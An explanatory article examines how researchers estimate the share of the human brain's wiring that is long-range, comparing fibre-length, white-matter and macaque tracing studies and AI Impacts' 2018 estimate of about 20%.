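# How much of the brain's wiring is long-range and how much is local

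## Deciding what counts as a long-range connection

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, joined by thin fibres. Many of these fibres end within a millimetre of their cell, while others run for ten centimetres or more to the opposite side of the head. The split between local and long-range wiring matters to anyone studying how the brain's regions work together, and to some AI forecasters, because a computer that worked like a brain would have to move information in a similar way. *Transmitting fibers in the brain*, a 2018 article from the AI forecasting organisation AI Impacts, estimates that the brain has roughly 850,000 km of fibre, about 20% of it long-range. Other published shares run from about 3% to over 90%, largely because researchers draw the line between local and long-range in different places and count different things on each side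 of it.

### The parts of the wiring

A neuron has a cell body and two kinds of fibre. Its dendrites receive signals from other neurons, and its axon sends signals out. The axon usually branches, and it passes signals on at synapses, contact points where it releases chemicals that excite or inhibit the next cell. Axons range in length from a fraction of a centimetre to more than a metre, according to Kelly's *Neurons and Glia*, a primer from the Society for Neuroscience. Dendrites stay near the cell body. AI Impacts examined human pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cerebral cortex, and found that the longest dendritic branch reached on average about a third of a millimetre from the cell body. Axons therefore make all of the brain's long-range connections.

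Brain tissue is either grey matter or white matter, and the two are easy to tell apart by eye in a sliced brain. Grey matter holds the cell bodies, the dendrites and most of the synapses. White matter consists mainly of axons wrapped in many layers of myelin, according to Merck Manuals' *Overview of the Nervous System*. Myelin is a fatty substance that insulates the axons, speeds their signals and gives white matter its colour.

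The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet of grey matter on the brain's surface. Anatomists divide it into areas, each with its own cell structure, connections and function, but disagree on how many there are. *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures* (Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues, 2013) divides the macaque monkey's cortex into 91 areas. *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* (Rosen and Halgren, 2022) uses a map of the human cortex with 180 areas in each hemisphere.

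### Why forecasters asked

Comparisons of computers with brains have mostly used the number of operations each performs per second. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, proposed comparing communication instead, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine passes information along the links of a large network. In large computers, moving data often takes more work than calculating with it. If you add processors to a machine, the number of connections they need to communicate quickly grows faster than the number of processors. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argued that the brain, which is also a large computer, probably faces the same problem.

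But the TEPS benchmark runs on a randomly generated network, and nobody thinks the brain's connections are random. If most of them are short, the brain's traffic should be somewhat easier to handle than the benchmark's. The next question was therefore how the brain's wiring is laid out. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the question, and Tegan McCaslin did the research. In her post introducing the results, *Brain wiring: the long and short of it* (30 March 2018), McCaslin (2018) explained that the purpose was to find out how hard it will be to move information from place to place, supposing that engineers can already supply the brain's computing power.

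Estimates of the brain's wiring rely on studies done for other purposes, with their own definitions of "local". McCaslin was still looking up figures after forty hours. Even the number of neurons was uncertain. Textbooks had long given 100 billion, but one author could not trace that figure to any primary source from before the late 2000s. Cells are hard to study in such numbers and detail, but McCaslin thought the simplest explanation was that nobody had previously had a good reason to want the total length of a brain's fibres.

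A good estimate of the long-range share also wouldn't settle the hardware question by itself. AI Impacts pointed out that one can imagine brain-like machines in which long-distance communication is the main limit, and others in which it is trivial compared with short-distance communication, so the estimate becomes useful once somebody has a particular design in mind.

### Where to draw the line

The simplest way to separate long-range from local connections is by distance. *A Phenomenological Theory of Spatially Structured Local Synaptic Connectivity* sets the boundary at one millimetre, roughly how far a cortical neuron's bushy branches spread. *Robustness of connectome harmonics* uses "local" for grey-matter connections of 1 to 6 mm, so a 3 mm grey-matter connection is long-range in the first paper and local in the second.

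Modellers often define local connections as those within a small column of cortex, rather than those shorter than a set distance. In *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex*, Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2017) used the column under one square millimetre of surface because data on local circuits are best at that scale. They sorted the synapses on each neuron by where the signal comes from: inside the column, elsewhere in the same area, another area of the visual cortex, or anywhere else. Readers can add up these categories to suit whichever boundary they prefer.

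Many anatomists count a connection as long-range if it crosses the border between two cortical areas. They do so because different areas have different functions, and a connection that crosses a border carries information between them. But this definition depends on how the cortex is mapped. If an anatomist splits one area into two, some local connections become long-range even though the tissue has not changed. A fibre that stays within a large area may also be longer than one that joins two small neighbouring areas.

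A stricter definition counts only connections that reach past the neighbouring areas. For *Weight consistency specifies regularities of macaque cortical networks*, experimenters injected a tracer into eight areas of the macaque cortex and looked for the neurons that send axons to the injected spots. About 80% of them lay in the same area as the injection, 15% in neighbouring areas, 3% in more distant cortex and 1.3% below the cortex. If every connection from outside the injected area counts as long-range, the long-range share is about 19%. If connections from neighbouring areas are excluded, it falls to 3%, or a little over 4% with the input from below the cortex. In humans, Rosen and Halgren used a different method and estimated that under 22% of pyramidal cells send an axon out of their area and under 11% send one past the adjacent areas. *A Proposed Human Structural Brain Connectivity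 Matrix* uses a still stricter definition, which counts only connections between different lobes of the brain and excludes those between areas that touch across the border between two lobes.

The remaining option, which AI Impacts chose, is to call a connection long-range if it runs through white matter in a myelinated fibre. A bare axon conducts slowly, so past a certain length it needs myelin. But myelin takes up room, and a myelinated stretch cannot form synapses with the cells it passes. The argument is that a brain with little space and energy to spare would be unlikely to myelinate short connections, so myelinated fibres are long. This definition is also practical because the boundary between grey and white matter is visible in the tissue.

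One weakness in the argument is that some myelin covers local fibres. *A large fraction of neocortical myelin ensheathes axons of local inhibitory neurons* (Micheva, Wolman and colleagues, 2016) reports that, in mouse cortex, these neurons, which damp down the activity of nearby cells, account for half of the myelin in one of the upper layers and a quarter in the layer below it. *Distinctive Structural and Molecular Features of Myelinated Inhibitory Axons in Human Neocortex* describes the same kind of fibre in tissue surgically removed from patients. This weakens the reasoning more than the result, because AI Impacts took its long-range total from a measurement of white matter alone, which did not include the myelin in grey matter.

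Another problem is that white matter contains many fairly short fibres. U-fibres leave the cortex, pass just beneath a fold and re-enter the cortex, usually in a neighbouring area. *Mapping Short Association Fibers in the Early Cortical Visual Processing Stream* gives their length as 3 to 30 mm and their share of all white-matter fibres in the human brain as almost 90%. *The Nomenclature of Human White Matter Association Pathways* gives a similar estimate, in which only about 2% of the fibres linking cortex to cortex within a hemisphere are long-range. It adds that these counts rest on assumptions that still need confirming. That caution seems right, because as late as June 2026, Capen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026) noted in *Connectional neuroanatomy of U-fibers in the rhesus monkey brain* that nobody had systematically checked how common U-fibres are in primates by tracing actual axons.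 Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* that short fibres are also thinner and less myelinated than long ones, so a count that relies on detecting myelin may miss more of them.

Whether a U-fibre should count as long-range depends on the question. AI Impacts put the average local connection at 0.68 mm, and a 20 mm U-fibre is about thirty times as long. It is reasonable to call that long-range when studying the resources needed to carry signals over a distance, but clearly not when studying how much distant brain regions communicate.

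A connection can come from outside a cortical area without passing through the white matter, though some models assume otherwise. Johnson and Frostig (2018), in *Long-Range, Border-Crossing, Horizontal Axon Radiations Are a Common Feature*, describe axons in the rat that spread sideways through the grey matter and cross from one area into another. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* divides synapses into those from within the area and those that arrive through the white matter, so it has no category for connections like these.

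### What to count

Once the boundary is fixed, one still has to choose what to add up on each side.

Fibre length is the unit to use for questions about space and material, because an axon's length multiplied by its cross-sectional area gives the volume it fills. Rosen and Halgren used this to check their results. The axons they had estimated between cortical areas would fill about 96% of the white matter in the hemispheres, leaving little room for more. Length can be measured with or without dendrites. AI Impacts included them, which lowers the long-range share because dendrites are all local.

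Synapses are the unit for questions about the signals a neuron receives, because each synapse counts once whether its signal comes from ten centimetres away or from a neighbouring cell. A synapse also corresponds to an "edge" in TEPS.

Counting source neurons or axons gives the number of separate lines. To count source neurons, experimenters inject a tracer that axon endings absorb and carry back to their cell bodies, and then count the coloured cells in each part of the brain. The macaque percentages above come from this method, so they are shares of neurons. To convert them into shares of synapses, Schmidt and colleagues had to assume that near and distant neurons each form the same number of synapses in the target area, though they acknowledged evidence that the number differs between some kinds of connection. *A strong direct link from the layer 3/4 border to layer 6* mentions that the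 conversion would also work if a neuron's chance of picking up the tracer rose in proportion to the number of synapses it has at the injection site.

Rosen and Halgren estimated that under 22% of an area's pyramidal cells send signals out of it. They started from brain scans that show the relative strength of the connections between areas. To convert these strengths into numbers of axons, they used microscope counts that other researchers had made in the corpus callosum, the thick bridge between the hemispheres. They then divided the number of axons by the number of pyramidal cells. The result is close to the macaque figure of about 19%, but that figure is a share of the cells that supply one spot, so neither confirms the other.

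### Four neurons, several answers

An invented example makes the size of these effects clearer. Take four neurons in one cortical area. Three are purely local: each has 20 mm of axon, all of it inside the area, with 6,000 synapses along its branches. The fourth sends a myelinated axon 100 mm through the white matter without making a single contact on the way. In a distant area it then divides into another 20 mm of bare branches, which form 2,000 synapses. Each of the four also has 5 mm of dendrite. (Real neurons of the fourth kind generally make contacts near home as well; leaving those out keeps the sums short.)

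| What one counts | Long-range = everything outside the home area | Long-range = the myelinated stretch only |
|---|---|---|
| Axon length | 120 of 180 mm (67%) | 100 of 180 mm (56%) |
| Axon and dendrite length | 120 of 200 mm (60%) | 100 of 200 mm (50%) |
| Synapses | 2,000 of 20,000 (10%) | 0 of 20,000 (0%) |
| Source neurons | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

For the same four cells, long-range connections account for 67% of axon length and 10% of synapses. If the distant area were 100 mm farther away, the share by axon length would rise to 79%, but the shares by synapses and by neurons would not change.

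The zero in the table comes from using myelin to separate long-range from local wiring. Myelinated stretches of axon form no synapses, so under a literal reading of that definition the brain has no long-range synapses. Counting long-range synapses requires classifying the whole axon by where it goes, including the unmyelinated branches at its far end. AI Impacts was measuring length, so it could count those branches as local.

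## Measuring fibre length and the long-range share of it

The 20% figure from AI Impacts comes from a short calculation. McCaslin estimated the amount of local wiring by multiplying the number of neurons of each common type by the length of fibre on one neuron of that type. He took the figure for long-range wiring from another team's measurement of white matter.

### Adding up cells

| Part of the wiring | Cells | Fibre per cell | Total length |
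|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, estimated from rodents | 16 billion | 10 mm axon + 4 mm dendrite | 220,000 km |
| Cortex, estimated from human pyramidal cells | 10.5–13.6 billion | 20 mm axon + 3 mm dendrite | 240,000–310,000 km |
| Cerebellum, granule cells | 50 billion | 6.6 mm | 330,000 km |
| Cerebellum, other cells | 13–20 billion | 4–10 mm | 55,000–86,000 km |
| Myelinated fibre in white matter | – | – | 150,000–180,000 km |

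The two cortical rows are alternatives, so the total includes only one. Adding a little for the cortex's smaller neurons brings the local wiring to 610,000–740,000 km and all the fibre to 760,000–920,000 km.

The rodent estimate is based on Braitenberg and Schüz's *Density of Axons* (1998), which treats total fibre length as a rough measure of how much information a piece of brain can handle. They used electron microscope pictures to estimate how much of the tissue was axon and how much was dendrite. From these proportions and the average fibre thickness, they calculated that each cubic millimetre contains 4 km of axon and 456 m of dendrite. They estimated that an average neuron's axon is 10 to 40 mm long. AI Impacts used 10 mm, so its figure of 220,000 km is a minimum. At 40 mm, the cortex would hold about 700,000 km, and the long-range share of the whole brain would drop to 13%.

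To check this, McCaslin downloaded digital reconstructions of 2,130 human pyramidal cells. Their dendrites averaged 3.4 mm, but only 243 of the reconstructions included any axon. The axon lengths clustered around 0.1 mm and 20 mm, and she took the longer value as closer to the truth. This was sensible because anatomists often reconstruct neurons from thin slices of brain, and slicing cuts off any part of the neuron that extends beyond the slice. *Axonal and dendritic density field estimation from incomplete single-slice neuronal reconstructions* corrected for this in rat cells from slices 0.3 mm thick, and the corrections were much larger for axons than for dendrites. Still, the two cortical estimates agree less well than their totals suggest, since one gives each neuron twice as much axon as the other.

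The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure under the back of the brain, contributes more fibre than the cortex. Most of its neurons are tiny granule cells. Each sends an axon up towards the surface, where it splits into a T whose crossbar is about 6 mm long. The axons of fifty billion granule cells add up to 330,000 km. Including its other cells, the cerebellum accounts for about 60% of the local wiring and half of all the brain's fibre.

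So the answer depends heavily on the number of granule cells. Marner (2012), a Danish thesis on measuring communication between neurons, cites 109 billion. That is hard to reconcile with newer counts of 86 billion neurons in the whole brain, but if correct, it would add almost 400,000 km of fibre and lower the long-range share to 13%. Errors about the rarer cells matter much less. AI Impacts assumed 0.6 to 1 billion Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's large output neurons, with about 10 mm of fibre each. The thesis cites only 28 million, while *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells* reports up to 64 mm of dendrite per human cell. With either set of figures, Purkinje cells contribute at most 10,000 km.

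The total also includes the cerebellum's local fibre, even though the white matter measurement covered the cerebral hemispheres but not the cerebellum. Excluding the cerebellum makes the long-range share 32–45% on AI Impacts' own numbers. Excluding the cortex's dendrites instead, which come to about 64,000 km, only raises the share from 20% to 21%.

### Counting rings in white matter

The long-range total comes from a 2003 study by Lisbeth Marner and three colleagues. They found 176,000 km of myelinated fibre in men and 149,000 km in women at age 20, and about 45% less at age 80.

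Nobody can trace that much fibre, so they sampled it. As Marner explains, they picked one hemisphere at random, cut it into about 26 slabs and kept every third or fourth. Laying a grid of points over the slabs and counting the points that fell on white matter gave the volume of white matter. They then took small needle biopsies from random spots, turned each one to a random angle, sliced it very thinly and stained it. Under the microscope a myelinated fibre shows up as a dark ring. The length density follows from the number of rings:

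length density = 2 × number of rings ÷ area searched

The factor of 2 is needed because fibres at random angles cross the slice, on average, half as often as fibres that run straight through it. Multiplying the length density by the volume of white matter gives the total length.

In *Stereology of neuronal connections*, Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003) give a worked example whose result dates from a 1997 study. In five women with an average age of 38, they found 249 km of fibre per cubic centimetre and 475 cubic centimetres of white matter, which makes 118,000 km. They counted only about 300 rings per brain, in a total area roughly a twentieth of a millimetre square. Because the sampling was random, this was enough to give an estimated error of 6 or 7% for each brain.

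Age explains much of the gap between 118,000 km and 149,000 km. If women lose fibre at a steady rate between 20 and 80, the 2003 figures imply about 129,000 km at 38 and 89,000 km at 74. Tang and colleagues found 118,000 km in their five younger women and 86,000 km in five women averaging 74. Three of the 2003 ageing study's four authors also worked on this one, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The loss may not be steady, though, since the oldest of the five younger women, at 57, had the most fibre.

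AI Impacts' range of 150,000–180,000 km therefore describes young adults. If local wiring is held at 675,000 km, the middle of its range, the long-range share falls from 21% at age 20 to 13% at age 80 in men, and from 18% to 11% in women. Holding local wiring fixed is a simplification, although *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) reports that the number of cortical neurons differs by less than 10% between the ages of 20 and 90.

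Counting rings only works if each ring contains one axon. Marner describes myelin as a spiral that a neighbouring cell wraps around an individual axon. AI Impacts wrote that axons in white matter often share a single sheath, in which case the method would miss many of them, but this appears to be a mistake.

The method does miss any bare axons that run through white matter, because they leave no ring. It may also miss very thin myelinated axons. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, used an electron microscope and found some only 0.16 micrometres across inside the sheath, about the limit of what an ordinary light microscope can resolve. Shrinkage has the opposite effect. Tissue shrinks during preparation, which packs the fibres closer together and makes the total too high. Marner calls this the hardest error to correct. Tang and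 colleagues measured so little shrinkage in white matter (1.5% in the younger brains and 6.7% in the older ones) that they made no correction for it.

### A check from brain scans

Rosen and Halgren's count of the axons between cortical areas gives another way to test these totals. They used scans of 1,065 people, in which software had tracked the movement of water through the white matter and drawn lines along the likely routes of fibres. In the average brain, about 125 million of these lines crossed the corpus callosum. The microscope counts they relied on gave 370,000 axons per square millimetre there, and the cross-section of the corpus callosum averaged 689 square millimetres, so it contained about 260 million axons, or about two per line. At that ratio, the lines between all cortical areas represent 2.43 billion axons.

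They estimated that the axons fill 430,000 cubic millimetres and that each has a cross-section of 2.7 millionths of a square millimetre, including its myelin and the space around it. They did not publish a total length, but dividing the volume by the cross-section gives 159,000 km, an average of 65 mm per axon.

That total is between the 2003 figures for young men and young women. The agreement is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because any set of axons that nearly fills the white matter, at the thickness assumed here, will add up to about 160,000 km. The evidence is that the estimated axons do nearly fill the white matter, when they could have come to a third of its volume or three times as much. In fact, when Rosen and Halgren repeated the work with lines drawn by different software, they got only 840 million axons, which would total 55,000 km at the same average length.

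The conversion rate is also uncertain. *The total number of myelinated nerve fibers is reduced in corpus callosum* (Rimvall, Riise and Pakkenberg, 2018) reports only 90 million myelinated fibres in healthy women with an average age of about 81. A 45% loss over a lifetime would reduce 260 million fibres to about 140 million, so age can't fully explain the low count. *The highways and byways of the brain* (Hilgetag and Zikopoulos, 2022), a commentary on the axon count, warns that the orderly fibres of the corpus callosum may be a poor guide to the more mixed tracts elsewhere.

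U-fibres are a further difficulty. Rosen and Halgren suggest that the roughly 9 billion pyramidal cells whose axons stay within their own area have short horizontal fibres or U-fibres. But by their estimate, interareal axons already fill 96% of the white matter. If each of those 9 billion cells sent even 10 mm of equally thick axon through the white matter, these axons would take up more than half of its volume. So either most of them never leave the grey matter, or they are very thin, or the long axons take up less room than estimated.

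Even with these doubts, the result is evidence against the AI Impacts article's estimate that the long-range fibre connecting parts of the cerebrum to each other totals 50,000 km or less. That estimate assumed 250 million axons in the corpus callosum and another 250 million within the hemispheres, each 10 cm long, but Rosen and Halgren found over 2 billion within the hemispheres. The article supposed that the remaining 100,000 km or more of white-matter fibre belonged to the cerebellum and the structures below the cortex. But the samples didn't include the cerebellum, and Rosen and Halgren calculate that fibres from the thalamus, the main relay station below the cortex, would fill only about 4% of the white matter, even on generous assumptions.

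The 20% figure is unaffected, because it uses the measured total and not the 50,000 km. AI Impacts had noted that long-range fibre made up 14% of the cerebrum's wiring, close enough to 20% to suggest that both figures were about right. Replacing 50,000 km with 159,000 km raises the cerebral share to 33–42%, so the two figures no longer support each other.

### How much fibre the cortex holds

All of these shares depend on the length of local wiring in the cortex, which is the least reliable number in the calculation. AI Impacts based it on the length of axon per neuron in rodents. Using the length per cubic millimetre would be equally reasonable, and gives a result about ten times as large. Tang and colleagues measured the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, at 590,000 cubic millimetres in five young men. At 4 km per cubic millimetre, it would contain 2.4 million km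 of axon, and the long-range share would be about 6%. This is a rough calculation from two published figures, and none of these researchers has proposed it as an estimate.

The two methods disagree because human neurons are much farther apart than mouse neurons. *Of mice and men* gives about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in the human temporal cortex and 137,600 in the mouse's. If a cubic millimetre of each held 4 km of axon, the average would be about 156 mm per human neuron and 29 mm per mouse neuron. AI Impacts knew that neurons are sparser in large brains but thought this made little difference, since cell bodies take up so little room. That reasoning supports equal fibre per cubic millimetre, but the calculation assumed equal fibre per neuron, and both can't be true when the densities differ.

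The rodent density seems sound, and may even be low. In *Tracing nerve fibers with volume electron microscopy to quantitatively analyze brain connectivity*, Turegano-Lopez, de las Pozas and colleagues (2024) followed every fibre through two blocks of mouse cortex, each about 8 micrometres across, one from the top layer and one from the third. They found about 7 km of axon per cubic millimetre in the top layer and 4.5 km in the third. Thin fibres that formed no synapse inside the block, most of which looked like axons, added another 1.4 km in the top layer and 2.4 km in the third. The researchers chose spots without cell bodies or blood vessels, so the density over the whole cortex would be a little lower. Tissue without these fills 86–96% of the grey matter in one part of the human cortex, according to *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*.

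Axon density may not be the same in people as in rodents. The best evidence that it is comes from cats. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* cites 3.9 km of axon per cubic millimetre in the cat's visual cortex, almost the same as in rodents, even though the cat's brain is far larger.

Synapse counts point to a lower figure. Tang and colleagues found 0.28 synapses per cubic micrometre of human neocortex, where Turegano-Lopez and colleagues found 1.1 to 1.8 in the mouse. Mouse axons in those two layers form about one synapse every 4 micrometres. If human axons do the same, human cortex has only about 1.2 km of axon per cubic millimetre, or 0.7 million km in all. *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* supports this. It reports about 12,000 incoming synapses on a mouse pyramidal cell and 15,000 on a human one, a modest rise that is hard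 to square with five times as much axon per neuron, unless human axons form synapses much less often along their length. (The 15,000 is also about twice the average that Tang and colleagues obtained for all cortical neurons. If every one of 16 billion neurons received that many, the same reasoning would give about 1 million km.)

The table below shows how each assumption changes the long-range share. It uses 165,000 km of long-range fibre and 405,000 km in the cerebellum throughout. The lower three rows include 64,000 km of dendrite.

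| Assumption about the cortex | Local fibre in the cortex | Long-range share, whole brain | Long-range share without the cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' range | 220,000–320,000 km | 20% | 38% |
| As much axon per neuron as in the mouse (29 mm) | 530,000 km | 15% | 24% |
| Synapses as closely spaced along the axon as in the mouse | 750,000 km | 12% | 18% |
| As much axon per cubic millimetre as in rodents | 2.4 million km | 6% | 6% |

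The two middle rows are the most believable because they account for how sparse neurons and synapses are in human tissue. By those figures, 20% is too high for the whole brain but about right for the cerebrum alone.

### Following whole axons

These shares count the end branches of long-range axons as local. Such branching is extensive in the mouse, where researchers can now trace single axons from end to end. *Generating brain-wide connectome using synthetic axonal morphologies* (Petkantchin, Berchet and colleagues, 2025) reports that local axons total about 20 mm, while long-range ones can exceed 50 mm and reach 400 mm. A mouse's brain is less than 2 cm long, so most of a 400 mm axon must be branches. Cells deep in the mouse forebrain that release acetylcholine are an extreme case. *Complete morphologies of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons in the mouse* traced four of them, each with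 11 to 49 cm of axon, and cites an estimate of 1,300 m for the total length of such axons in the cortex.

If the 2.43 billion axons between areas each have a total length of 50 to 400 mm, as in the mouse, and the other 9 billion pyramidal cells have 20 mm each, then the cells that send an axon out of their area would account for between 40% and 84% of all the pyramidal axon in the cortex and its white matter. The 20 mm matches the value that AI Impacts gave to every human pyramidal cell, including those with long-range axons. Human axons travel farther than mouse axons, so 40% is probably too low. With 65 mm in the white matter and only 20 mm of branches, the share would already be 53%.

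## Measuring the share of synapses that are long-range

Fibre length shows how much material the long-range wiring takes up, but not how much of a neuron's input arrives through it. Measuring that input directly would require listing the thousands of synapses on a neuron and tracing each incoming axon back to its cell body, which nobody can yet do in a large brain. Instead, researchers count the neurons that supply a small spot of cortex and use their number as a guide to the number of synapses.

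### Counting the cells that supply one spot

These counts come from retrograde tracing, the method used for the macaque percentages given earlier. Researchers inject a dye into one spot, and it travels back along the axons that end there and colours the cell bodies of those neurons.

*A Weighted and Directed Interareal Connectivity Matrix for Macaque Cerebral Cortex* (Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure in detail. The researchers made 39 injections in 29 of the macaque's 91 cortical areas and cut the brains into slices 40 micrometres thick. They used a computer-linked microscope to record the positions of the coloured cells in one slice in three. For each source area, they divided the number of coloured cells by the total number of coloured cells in the brain.

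They also calculated a fraction that excludes the cells in the injected area, which is easy to confuse with the first. About 80% of the coloured cells lie in the injected area, so excluding them makes every other area's share about five times as large. An area that contains 10% of the coloured cells outside the injected area contains only about 2% of all the coloured cells.

The percentages quoted earlier from the eight-area study, *Weight consistency specifies regularities of macaque cortical networks*, are shares of a total that includes the injected area. About 19% of the cells were outside that area. Three of the eight areas were at the back of the brain and five were in other lobes. In their 2013 review, Markov and colleagues round the figures to about 20% from other areas and about 5% from beyond the neighbours. Schmidt and colleagues use 21%, because the same group's data gave an average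 of 79% from within the area, with little variation among the nine areas measured. So the 19%, 20% and 21% figures are not independent measurements.

The method can overestimate the long-range share if dye leaks into the white matter, where passing axons may absorb it. The experimenter then counts cells that form no synapses near the injection site. Markov and colleagues had slight leaks in six areas but thought them unlikely to matter much. They searched only the injected hemisphere, so their long-range share is too low because it leaves out neurons that send axons across from the other hemisphere.

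The small contribution from below the cortex (1.3%) is easier to believe because it agrees with a direct count of synapses. Axons from the thalamus form only about 6% of the excitatory synapses in layer 4 of the cat's primary visual cortex, even though that layer is one of their main destinations.

### How connections thin out with distance

The 20% depends on where anatomists draw the borders between areas. Distance doesn't, and Markov and colleagues found that the number of coloured neurons falls off exponentially with it:

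number of neurons at distance *d* ∝ e^(−0.188*d*), with *d* in millimetres

At this rate, the number halves every 3.7 mm and falls by about 85% every 10 mm. The review attributes the decline to the extra energy that longer axons use. To test the idea, the researchers generated random networks in which connections became rarer with length at this rate, and others in which length had no effect. Only the first kind reproduced the large groups of areas in the macaque's cortex in which every area connects to every other.

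Most of the possible links between areas exist, but many consist of very few neurons. Among the 29 injected areas, 536 of the 812 possible one-way links (66%) exist. Almost all areas within 10 mm of an injected area send it some axons, and so do just under 40% of those at least 40 mm away. But the exponential rule implies that less than a thousandth as many neurons send axons from 40 mm away as from close by. The strongest links are about 100,000 times as strong as the weakest.

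The weak links also tend to be long. When Markov and colleagues removed links from their network one by one, starting with the weakest, they could delete 76% of them before their measure of the network's overall capacity changed. The deleted links averaged 27 mm in length and the remaining ones 16 mm. Counting pathways would therefore make long-range wiring look much more important than counting neurons does.

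The rate of decline depends on how one measures it. Schmidt and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the same group's data and got a decay rate of 0.11 per millimetre, so strength halves every 6.3 mm instead of every 3.7 mm. They compared whole areas, using the median distance between each pair, whereas the review counted individual projections. The curve for whole areas also depends on how the map divides the brain into areas.

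### Columns and areas

A study of the cat's visual cortex appears at first to contradict the macaque results. Stepanyants, Martinez and colleagues (2009), in *The fractions of short- and long-range connections in the visual cortex*, used reconstructed neurons to estimate where the synapses in a narrow column of tissue come from. Near the axis of a column 200 micrometres across, 92% of the excitatory synapses came from neurons outside the column. For a column 800 micrometres across, the share was still 76%.

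The results are compatible because "outside the column" includes the rest of the same cortical area. The wider column extends only 0.4 mm from its axis, while Markov and colleagues report that over 70% of the projections to a spot in the macaque cortex come from within 1.5 to 2.5 mm. Most of those neurons count as local if the boundary is the edge of the area, but many count as long-range if it is the edge of the column. If neurons in other areas account for about 20 of the 76 percentage points, neurons in the same area account for the other 56.

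Schmidt and colleagues joined the two scales in their model of the macaque's visual cortex. They started with the 79% of inputs that come from within an area. To divide these between the column and its surroundings, they assumed that the chance of a connection between two neurons falls with distance along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.297 mm. Their column, which lies under one square millimetre of surface, has a radius of 0.56 mm. They then used the tracing data to distribute the remaining 21% among other areas, filling gaps with their exponential curve. The average neuron's inputs come out as follows:

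| Where the input comes from | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| The same square millimetre | 50.1% |
| The rest of the same area | 28.5% |
| The other 31 visual areas in the model | 18.1% |
| Other cortex and structures below the cortex | 3.3% |

The long-range share of synapses is 50% if "local" means within the column, 21% if it means within the area, and 3% if it means within the visual cortex.

The split between the top two rows is less reliable than their sum. For a neuron at the centre of an 800-micrometre column, the bell curve implies that 53% of inputs come from outside the column, well below the 76% found in the cat. The cat figure covers only excitatory synapses, and inhibitory neurons usually have short axons, which explains part of the gap. But even if a fifth of all synapses were inhibitory and all of them came from inside the column, the share from outside would still be 61%.

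A more likely explanation is that a bell curve falls too steeply. Neurons also form clusters of synapses farther away in the same area, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits these. The 50.1% is therefore probably too high and the 28.5% too low. The omission doesn't affect the 21% from outside the area, which comes from the tracing data.

### From macaques to humans

Retrograde tracing requires injecting a living brain and then slicing it, so there are no equivalent figures for people. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* adjusts the macaque share for the size of the human brain. It relies on a rule from comparisons between species: as the number of neurons in the grey matter grows, the share that send an axon into the white matter falls in proportion to that number raised to the power −0.16. With 1.4 billion such neurons in the macaque and 16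 billion in humans, the calculation is:

0.21 × (16 ÷ 1.4)^(−0.16) = 0.21 × 0.68 ≈ 0.14

By this estimate, about 14% of the synapses in the human cortex come from outside the area and 86% from within it.

The formula uses only one human measurement, the number of neurons. If the share didn't change with brain size, the human estimate would still be 21%, so the scaling rule accounts for the whole difference between the two species.

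Another problem is that the rule describes the share of neurons that send an axon into the white matter, whereas the 21% it is used to scale is the share of cells supplying one spot that lie outside that spot's area. A neuron with a long axon usually has branches near its cell body too, and a tracer injected there would mark it as local. Every neuron could therefore send an axon to another area and the tracing share could still be 21%. The calculation works only if both shares shrink at the same rate as brains get larger. Rosen and Halgren's upper limit of 22% for human pyramidal cells that send an axon out of their area is equally compatible with 14% and 21%.

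Leaving out the opposite hemisphere is probably a smaller problem. Rosen and Halgren's axon counts imply about 12 connections between the hemispheres for every 100 between areas of the same hemisphere. If the same ratio applies here, including the opposite hemisphere would raise the long-range share from 14% to about 16%.

The choice of map could matter more. The macaque figure comes from a map with 91 areas, while the human model divides a much larger hemisphere into 34. Larger areas contain more of their own connections, so the share of connections that come from outside an area should be lower on the human map, and the formula doesn't correct for this.

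The modellers also simulated the network's activity, using 3.47 million neurons joined by 42.8 billion synapses, with one column for each area. When local and long-range synapses were equally strong, the areas had little influence on one another. The simulated activity matched recordings and brain scans best when the modellers strengthened the synapses between areas. Long-range synapses may therefore be stronger than local ones, or they may make up more than 14% of the total. The simulation can't show which, because either would increase the input from other areas.

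### Turning neurons into synapses

Both models assume that each near neuron and each distant neuron form the same number of synapses in the target area, and their estimates depend heavily on this. If a spot is supplied by 80 local neurons and 20 distant ones, and each forms 100 synapses there, 20% of the synapses are long-range. If each distant neuron forms only 50, the share falls to 11%. If each forms 200, it rises to 33%. The same halving or doubling would put the human estimate anywhere from 8% to 25%.

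Schmidt and colleagues acknowledged contrary evidence that the number of synapses each neuron forms appears to differ between feedforward axons, which carry signals from earlier stages of visual processing to later ones, and feedback axons, which carry them the other way. They still assumed no difference because this let them convert the tracing data directly into synapses.

Axons can differ widely in how densely they form synapses. In *The synaptic architecture of layer 5 thick tufted excitatory neurons*, Bodor, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2025) used electron microscopy to trace the axons of 12 large pyramidal cells through a block of mouse visual cortex. Inside the block, each cell formed between 182 and 937 synapses, with an average of 461 on 7.3 mm of axon. That is one synapse every 16 micrometres, compared with about one every 4 micrometres for the mouse axons that Turegano-Lopez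 and colleagues followed.

In an experiment that counts thousands of neurons, differences between cells of the same type should mostly cancel out, but differences between types may not. If cells with sparse synapses are more common among local sources than distant ones, or the reverse, the long-range share of neurons will differ from the long-range share of synapses however many cells the experimenters count. As noted earlier, this would not apply to a tracer that neurons pick up in proportion to their synapses.

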